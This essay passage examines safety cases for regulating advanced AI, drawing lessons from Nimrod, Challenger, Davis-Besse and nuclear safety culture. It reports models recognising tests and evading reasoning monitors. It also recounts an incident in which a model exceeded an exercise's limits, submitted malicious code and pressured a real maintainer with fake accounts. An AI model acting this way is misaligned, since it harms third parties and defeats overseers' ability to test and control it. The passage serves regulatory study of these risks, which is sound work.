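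The ministry also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose job was to catch such failures. The Independent reported when the Review came out that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading BAE's reports properly. The procedure failed despite having an author, an independent reviewer and a customer, because none of them carefully checked whether the aircraft was safe.

All of them assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". They kept assuming this even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished.

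Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and some consultants had never seen the equipment they were writing about. Auditors checked whether a company had followed the procedure, but not whether its argument was sound. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, also led by Lord Cullen, had heard the same complaints about outside consultants and auditors who "chase paper trails".

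Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For an AI developer, that would mean having the engineers who trained and tested the model write the safety case, rather than a consultancy that specialises in compliance. But those engineers may want their model released, so a regulator would need reviewers who read the safety case and test the engineers' claims.

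### Challenger and the acceptance of warning signs

RAF staff had known about fuel leaks on Nimrods since the 1970s, but the leaks no longer alarmed anyone. Haddon-Cave calls this "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose damaged seals Feynman wrote about.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttle kept returning safely, even from flights with more damage, and each safe return made it easier to approve the next flight. Engineers began to calculate how much rubber a ring could lose and still work, and reviewers came to treat erosion within that limit as an acceptable risk.

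On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters recommended waiting, because cold stiffens the boosters' rubber seals. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. The engineers had too little data to prove that the seals would fail. NASA managers challenged their recommendation, and the company's managers withdrew it. The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to delay. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

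An AI developer could also get used to a fault, as staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio got used to signs of corrosion. Suppose testers find that a model occasionally switches off the software that monitors it, and the developer delays the launch for a month. If nothing bad happens after the launch, the safety case for the next model may list the behaviour as a known issue, and the one after that may leave it out. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the first safety case to state which observations would invalidate it, and by checking later models against those original criteria.

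### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on several major accident investigations, thinks that writing a safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so the writer knows the conclusion before starting. Even an honest engineer can have this bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without it.

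Leveson prefers rules that prescribe which analyses a company must do, because, she argues, the company then can't select what it shows the regulator. Her main example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines, which doesn't use safety cases. Before the navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, it lost a submarine every two to three years on average. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson counts no losses in the following 48 years. The navy did lose the *Scorpion* in 1968, but that submarine had not been certified under SUBSAFE.

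Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE, doubts that the submarine example applies to other industries. One organisation runs the submarines, which come in only a few designs, whereas many companies run oil installations and almost every installation is different. His *Review of “The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”* adds that prescriptive rules also rest on the claim that whoever follows them will be safe, which is hard to prove. Advanced AI resembles the submarine fleet in that only a few large organisations develop it, but each new generation of models brings abilities that existing rules may not cover.

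Leveson also raised practical objections in a 2014 mailing-list discussion. She doubted that the US government would pay for enough regulators able to evaluate whatever argument a company chose to make. She also wrote that some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape rigorous standards and the cost of meeting them. Her evidence was anecdotal, consisting of calls from officials, engineers and company lawyers. But the incentive she describes is real, because a developer that dislikes a mandatory test has reason to prefer a system in which it can argue that the test is unnecessary.

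Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why the British and Australian regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. The Nimrod case shows how much depends on the quality of that challenge. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied to Leveson that every regime is vulnerable if the developer supplies the evidence. Leveson is right that a prescribed process leaves less room to select evidence, but a company can still carry out a required review and file the paperwork without anyone looking hard for faults.

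Another remedy is to search for faults while writing the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates this with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Beneath it are three claims, one for each known hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. After adding each level of the argument, the writers must look for defeaters before they continue. Defeaters are reasons to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

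A defeater can take two forms. A *rebuttal* is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the pump giving a patient an overdose. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the argument does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the manufacturer might have tested the pump with an earlier version of its software. The reviewer who noticed that Larkfield had run its biology tests on an unfinished model found an undercutting defeater, because those tests could not show that the finished model was harmless.

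Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming the safety case a "Risk Case", to remind authors that they are managing risk and should not assume safety. He shared the concerns of researchers at the University of York, who recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" and pointing out where they are not. An AI regulator could require every application to include the developer's best account of how its model might cause a disaster. A weak account would suggest that the developer had not looked very hard.

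### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for the method's value weak. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they have little reason to understate its success.

A 2017 study of safety cases by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but people who have spent years on a method may overrate it. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that the British safety case regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing the case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically.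 Views on the regulations' effect on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

Accident statistics do not show whether safety cases make an industry safer. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, after the safety case regime had started, so they cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after. Even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because in the same few years operators spent £1 billion on equipment and management systems and a new regulator took over.

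Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. In 2014 the chair of the US Chemical Safety Board held up Europe as an example, saying it had a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. Leveson replied that Britain had a good workplace safety record at least a century before it introduced safety cases.

Better research would be slow and expensive. Major disasters are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no company wants to pay to assure the same system twice just to compare methods. Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare safety cases with two other kinds of documentation by counting software-related incidents over five years. They suggest a more rigorous argument might make little difference to familiar software, such as a wheel-braking system, but might prevent accidents in something new, such as an unmanned aircraft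 that taxis by itself. If that is right, safety cases could be particularly useful for AI, but the hypothesis is untested.

The lack of good evidence for safety cases is a weak reason to abandon them, since most other safety methods lack it too. It is a stronger reason not to let them displace other safety work, because an engineer who spends three months polishing an argument for the regulator has three fewer months to test the model.

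### Safety cases compared with fixed rules

China has a fixed rule that a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Under a safety case regime, the developer would instead choose its own tests and explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues find advantages in both approaches.

| | Fixed rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Can become outdated and are hard to change | Developer can use new methods that suit the system |
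| Consistency | Same objective test for everyone | Depends on the regulator's judgment |
| Cost to developers | Often lower, unless the rules require pointless work | Usually higher, with less legal certainty |
| Cost to the regulator | High when writing and updating rules, lower when checking compliance | Set-up may be cheaper, but each review takes a lot of work |
| Ease of gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes | A poor argument may get past the reviewer |
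| Outside scrutiny | Rules are usually public and short | Cases may be long, technical and partly secret |

Developers could game both systems. A developer could train its model to pass the Chinese test. Under a safety case regime, it could choose the tests its model does best on and base a 300-page safety case on them. A skilled reviewer could catch that selection more easily than an inspector with a checklist could catch a model trained to the test, but an overworked reviewer might miss it. Regulators may also come to depend on companies for their expertise, a concern that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes made familiar in aviation.

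Buhl and colleagues think several conditions favour safety cases for advanced AI. Experts cannot yet say which precise measures would make a model safe enough, and rules are slow to change. Developers know more about their models than regulators do. The developers are also few and mostly rich, so a regulator would have a manageable number of cases to read, and most developers could afford to write them.

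A regulator can combine fixed rules with safety cases. Cullen recommended both for the offshore industry, and Wilkinson notes that Britain and Australia use both. An AI regulator could set fixed rules where good practice is already clear, for example by requiring a second person's consent before anyone moves model weights. It could require a safety case for questions that have no standard test, such as whether a model would deceive its operators. This would partly address Leveson's concern, because a developer could not argue its way out of the fixed rules.

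### Where AI differs

Offshore engineers know how oil and gas burn, and they can learn from decades of fires, leaks and near misses. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic failures. They can list the dangers people have thought of, but they have much less reason to believe the list is complete. Under the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb in British defence guidance, a safety case needs more argument, evidence and independent review when the problem and the solution are unfamiliar. Advanced AI is unfamiliar in both respects, so it would need a great deal of all three.

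AI also changes much faster than offshore installations or aircraft. British offshore operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years until the government eased this burden in 2005. The Nimrod safety case took almost four years to write, for an aircraft that had been flying for decades. If an AI safety case took as long, the developer would have replaced the model several times before the case was finished. A developer would have to write the case while building the model and keep the case updated after release.

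The scope of a safety case is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model. The manufacturer of an insulin pump can define "routine use" by pointing to the user's guide, but people use the same AI model to write poems, run companies' software and plan chemistry experiments. Developers can make the task manageable by arguing only that the model is safe from a few specified disasters, as Larkfield did with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Even a sound case of that kind would leave out any danger that nobody had thought to specify.

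Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. An oil platform does not become safer because an inspector is on board, although its crew may take more care that day. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent, because their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could eventually find the code and the people responsible. An AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, and there might be no line of code for a reviewer to find.

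## How would a regulator test the technical argument?

Larkfield claims that its model could not help an untrained person make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack. A reviewer would test this claim by going through the four parts of Larkfield's safety case: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

### What a reviewer checks

The scope of a safety case describes the system, who can use it and which changes would require a new case. It also contains assumptions that a reviewer has to check. Anthropic, for example, runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters were off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case that assumed the filters covered all traffic would have been wrong throughout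 that period, even if the filters did well in tests. A reviewer could look for such gaps by sampling conversations from every route into the model and checking the logs to see whether the filters ran.

The objectives define what counts as safe enough. Regulators usually set them, but Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use stand-ins for risk, such as a maximum score on a test of biological skills. The reviewer has to ask why a model scoring just under the maximum would be safe to sell.

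The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each subclaim and whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. Larkfield's subclaims about biology and cyberattacks could both be true of a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, so they would not show that the model is safe in general.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find such omissions. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent and divides the system into small units, such as one AI agent and the software that monitors it. The developer then asks how each unit could cause one of those outcomes alone, and then how several could do so together. For instance, one copy of a model might write faulty code, and a second copy, assigned as reviewer, might approve the code because it has the same blind spot.

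Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. The developer argues that the model is safe, somebody else argues that it is dangerous, and the regulator considers both arguments, as in a trial. Buhl and colleagues suggest having a third party write the risk case, since it would have less reason than the developer to understate the model's dangers.

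The reviewer should rerun the tests on which the conclusion depends most, and also try something the developer did not. If Larkfield reports that its model fails at a laboratory task, an outside assessor could spend two weeks training the model to do it.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that the regulator will accept. Wasil and colleagues suggest thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. In their sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both papers' figures are illustrative.

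The 1 in 100,000 figure has no stated time period. If it applied to each year, it would be a hundred times looser than Buhl's figure of 1 in 10 million a year. A regulator would also have to decide whether a limit applies to each system or to the whole industry. If 50 systems were each exactly at the limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 200,000 a year.

Other industries often set two limits on risk. A company may not operate if its risk is above the upper limit, and need do nothing more if it is below the lower one. Between the two, it must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, the principle Lord Cullen brought to the North Sea. Some developers of self-driving cars instead argue that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An AI developer could similarly compare a new model with the one already on sale, but if regulators accepted a slightly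 riskier model each time, the risk could gradually rise, as it did with the space shuttle's seals.

US rules require nuclear reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable records of how often terrorists succeed with a chatbot's help, so any figure in an AI safety case would depend heavily on expert judgment.

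### Four arguments that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. An *inability* argument holds that the model could not cause the disaster even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Testers list the ways in which a user or the model itself might try, then devise "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them should also fail to cause the disaster. The developer then trains the model on worked examples of those tasks, because ordinary prompting may not reveal everything it can do. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence of inability. The weak point is usually the list, because a handful of testers must be nearly as inventive as everyone who will use the model.

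In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of the harm, but claims that monitoring, filters and restricted access will prevent it. Testers assume that some users and some copies of the model are trying as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe, and they look for a way past the safeguards.

In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the model could do the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. This is hard to establish by testing. Users will collectively put far more effort into breaking a model than testers did, and a rare input that triggers disastrous behaviour may never come up before release. The developer might try to show that the model is not faking good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity, or to read from the model's internals whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues thought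 in 2024 that both approaches would probably need fundamental research advances.

The last kind of argument is *deference*, in which the developer relies on another AI system's judgment that the model is safe. The developer must first show that that system is trustworthy and judges at least as well as human experts. If the developer trained both systems in the same way, it must also show that they do not share faults.

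Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improved, and by 2026 the leading companies had begun to use the later ones. OpenAI used two of the arguments for GPT-5.6 in July. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the inability argument for AI self-improvement, where the models stayed below the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI treated the same models as High in biology and cybersecurity, so it relied on safeguards in those areas.

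OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also added an alignment test, which checks whether the model acts as intended. This test can block internal use and is a step towards a trustworthiness argument.

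Inability arguments stop working when models pass the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the model scored so well that the results no longer revealed a limit. Anthropic can write harder tests, but those will support an inability argument only until models pass them too.

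Control arguments also weaken as models improve. They assume that human testers can find any attack the model could find, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes this assumption as difficult to defend once a system is about as capable as human experts. Developers would then have to base safety cases for the most advanced systems on the systems' trustworthiness, which they have the least established methods for demonstrating.

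Clymer and colleagues graded sixteen specific arguments, and none got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI. One of the best relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. That may be getting harder, because GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, according to the publication Transformer.

### What a clean test record proves

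Suppose a developer runs its model *n* times on cases typical of real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, and rule out any higher failure rate with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small failure rates this value is close to 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such trials, and a single failure raises that number considerably.

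| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47.4 million |

A developer can automate 300,000 short conversations, but long tasks, in which a model works for hours with software tools, are much more expensive to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute did 43 runs when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of them. Even if it had stayed within the limits in all 43, its true failure rate could still have been almost 7%.

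Even 300,000 clean trials would not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. The failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if people used the model 100 million times a day. The trials also don't measure how much harm each failure would do. Most might be harmless, but a single one could give a terrorist the missing step in making a weapon.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose an input that makes the model behave disastrously turns up once in 50 million conversations. A set of 300,000 trials has a 0.6% chance of including it, but with 100 million conversations a day it would come up about twice daily. Attackers make this worse by searching for such inputs and sharing what they find. Rewording the same 50 questions 300,000 times also gives far fewer than 300,000 independent trials.

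Testing could not directly confirm that a risk is below one in ten million per year, since that would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. A developer has to calculate the risk from separate estimates. Suppose ten capable groups a year try to use a model for a mass killing, one in 100 gets past the safeguards, and one in 100 of those succeeds because of the model's help. The risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl's sample case. A reviewer would want to know where each number came from, and tests in which the safeguards hold are evidence only for the share of groups that get past them.

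### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in trials as it does in real use. If it can tell a trial from real use, as Volkswagen's cars could with emissions tests, the developer's results may be accurate but poor evidence of how the model behaves for customers. This problem is an undercutting defeater, and in 2026 it applied to some of the most capable models on sale.

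Apollo Research, an outside assessor, tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, Transformer reported. OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, describes still more signs that the model recognised it was being tested, according to extracts published by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In some tests, that model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which weakens a control argument too.

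Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model detects the test and so passes 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

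The UK AI Security Institute's incident raised the opposite question of what to conclude when a model behaves badly and its reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

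Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. During long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a second program supplied realistic responses to its actions. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

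After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. A reviewer therefore cannot learn how a model will act by asking it.

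The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. In some runs it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, partly because some models do this in real use too.

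Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety when the model may have suspected it was being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

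A reviewer can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work, as the institute did, and by separately examining runs in which the model's reasoning does not mention a test. Neither method fully solves it. OpenAI cautions that reasoning about grading and monitoring may not stay visible in what a model writes, so in some of those runs the model may have recognized the test without mentioning it. A regulator could also ask the developer to compare test results with the model's behavior during monitored use on real work inside the company, but that evidence exists only if the regulator has allowed internal use.

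### What developers have published

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest things to public safety cases for advanced AI. The first, a pilot in 2025, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but not negligible". It called the document a "risk report" because it was not arguing, as it would in a full safety case, that it had met a risk level set in advance.

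METR, a research group that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the report for Claude Opus 4.6, which set out eight ways sabotage might lead to disaster. These included planting flaws in code to help a future model, poisoning that model's training data, and running secretly inside the company. METR saw the unredacted text and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It then graded each claim on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed.

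METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, but it found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from its tests, and METR was "uncertain" about that. It thought the model's recognition that it was being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also considered the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities very thin, because it came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic employees.

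METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have that evidence. Feynman's objection to the shuttle programme, that past success does not show a risk is safe to take again, also applies to those weeks.

In May 2026 METR published a harsher review of another Anthropic report about the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A regulator that placed the burden of proof on the developer would have had to send the report back, even though its conclusion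 was probably right.

Anthropic's risk assessments grew more cautious over the year. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that oversees Anthropic can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

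In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR wrote the risk assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without the company's permission. An outside assessor can choose the questions and apply the same ones to every company, but it still depends on the companies for access.

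A regulator would find Anthropic's ratings difficult to use, because "very low" and "low" are not numbers. Someone could reasonably call a risk of 1 in 1,000 very low, but that is far above either of the limits proposed for biological weapons or mass deaths.

### How to state confidence in a safety case

METR's grades are one way to state confidence. They show a decision-maker which parts of an argument are weak without putting a number on the weakness. Clymer and colleagues offer the option of assigning a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities. For example, if a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the reviewer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%.

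However, the claims are rarely independent. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would both fail once in a million attempts if their failures were independent. But if one in ten of the attacks that beat the first also beats the second, both safeguards would fail once in 10,000 attempts. A reviewer should therefore ask what could defeat several safeguards at once, such as a model that can detect monitoring.

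Buhl and colleagues list several methods safety engineers have tried for handling such doubts systematically. One is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. If the reviewer comes to trust one laboratory's tests less, the network lowers the probability of every claim that relies on them. Other methods record separately how much of the doubt comes from evidence against a claim and how much from a lack of evidence. All of them depend on experts to supply the starting numbers, and METR's experience with staff surveys suggests that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

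The largest doubt is often whether the argument is right at all. A developer might calculate a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. The reviewer finds no fault, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. More tests of the kind already in the safety case would hardly change the total. Doubts about the company's competence or honesty would increase it further.

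To bring that contribution down to one in ten million, the reviewer would have to be 99.99% sure that the argument was sound. Given the state of testing in 2026, nobody could honestly be that sure about a model with dangerous abilities. A regulator that adopted Buhl's figure would have to refuse such models or limit the damage they could do if the argument was wrong. It could, for instance, approve a model only for a few hundred vetted customers.

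## How can outsiders assess a company's safety culture?

A reviewer who relies on a developer's own tests has to judge how much to trust the developer. Nuclear regulators have faced the same problem with power companies since the 1980s. They have developed ways to assess whether a company puts safety first, and a few studies have compared the results with how well the plants run.

### The nuclear agency's method

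The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began using the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It defines this as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that give safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (IAEA, 2016), a handbook, compares culture to an iceberg. Policies and behaviour are visible, but they rest on assumptions that employees may not know they hold, for example that nobody should contradict a senior engineer. These assumptions often survive when managers rewrite the procedures.

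Assessors usually begin with documents such as safety policies, accident investigations and performance data. These show how the company intends to behave, but they may show little more, because companies write many of them to satisfy outsiders or copy them from others in the industry.

An anonymous survey reaches more people than assessors could interview. It also lets assessors compare departments, or managers with their staff. The results are doubtful if fewer than 70% of staff respond, and even a good survey tends to reveal symptoms of problems but not their causes.

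Assessors also sit in on meetings and watch people work to learn what staff pay attention to. But people behave differently when watched, and an assessor can read too much into a few striking scenes. Interviews and focus groups help explain what the assessors saw. The IAEA prefers open questions, such as how the plant makes decisions about operational safety. Employees may hold back because interviews are not anonymous, and a senior colleague can silence everyone else in a focus group.

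Wasil and colleagues also include the study of past decisions in the work of the agency's visiting teams. An assessor picks a case in which safety conflicted with a deadline, then works out who knew about the problem, who objected and what happened to them. A company cannot easily stage this evidence for a visit, but meeting minutes may leave out important conversations.

Each method can catch what another misses. Suppose Larkfield's policy allows its head of testing to delay any launch, and 80% of staff agree in a survey that safety comes first. Assessors then attend a launch meeting where nobody mentions the unfinished tests. In an interview, a tester says that the last person to ask for a delay had to move to another team. Larkfield would have scored well on the policy and survey alone, while the interview alone might have reflected one employee's grudge. Assessors could check personnel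 records to confirm whether and when the transfer happened.

The IAEA designed its handbook for companies that want to learn about themselves, and warns that hunting for faults makes people defensive. It also conducts outside reviews at the request of the organisation being reviewed, according to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*. An AI regulator would have a harder job, since a developer waiting for approval has a strong reason to hide its weaknesses.

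### Davis-Besse and the American inspections

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a roughly football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

Staff had seen plenty of warnings. Rust and boric acid had clogged the radiation monitors' filters so badly that workers changed them every other day instead of every month. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to inspect the lid by the end of 2001, but the NRC agreed to let the reactor run until February 2002.

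The NRC kept the plant shut for two years and made FirstEnergy replace the lid and improve its safety culture. After the restart in 2004, independent assessors had to examine that culture every year for five years. In 2006 the NRC added safety culture to its routine inspections of all nuclear plants.

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could link their findings to weaknesses in a company's safety culture, as Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) describe in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. For example, if an inspector found that a maintenance worker had started a job without an approved work order, the inspector could tag the finding with the cultural weakness that contributed most to it, such as poor control of work. Under the 2011 rules, four findings with the same tag within 12 months usually counted as a theme, and the NRC could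 raise a formal issue if it was unhappy with the company's response.

Plants with serious problems get a full assessment. The NRC looks for the ten traits listed in *Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014). They include leaders who act on their commitment to safety, a questioning attitude among staff, cautious decision-making and an environment in which people can raise concerns without fear. At least two assessors must examine each trait independently, using at least two methods.

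Under instructions issued in April 2025, NRC inspectors ask for performance reviews, the rules for managers' bonuses and a year of minutes from senior meetings, including budget meetings. They can count how often supervisors mention deadlines compared with safety. They choose focus group members at random so that the company cannot pick them.

The NRC is most concerned when senior managers' behaviour contradicts the traits, when one critical department is weak in several of them, or when weaknesses are widespread. It records these problems as contributors to the plant's poor performance, and bases its response on that performance rather than on a poor assessment result alone. The response can range from extra inspections to an order to shut down.

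Dave Lochbaum, then a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that the NRC's 2011 policy statement praised good safety culture without requiring it (*NRC and Safety Culture*, 2014). The NRC did force the owners of Davis-Besse and some other troubled plants to fix their cultures. In *Chillin' at the NRC*, Lochbaum also cites a survey of the NRC's own staff in which 39 out of 100 did not believe they could take the truth up the chain of command. If staff don't pass bad news upward, the regulator's leaders may not learn what its inspectors have found.

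### Do culture surveys predict performance?

Morrow and colleagues, from the NRC and the nuclear industry's own safety institute, carried out the broadest comparison. In 2010 they surveyed staff at 63 of the 65 nuclear power sites in the United States. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers then compared each site's average rating with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

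Sites with better survey scores generally performed better. The correlation between scores and unplanned reactor shutdowns was −0.37 in the same year and −0.27 a year later. (A correlation of −1 would mean shutdowns fell in perfect step with rising scores, and 0 would mean no such relationship.) Of the 22 correlations between the overall score and the performance measures, 13 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The significant ones ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture scores accounted for 7% to 21% of the differences between sites on those measures.

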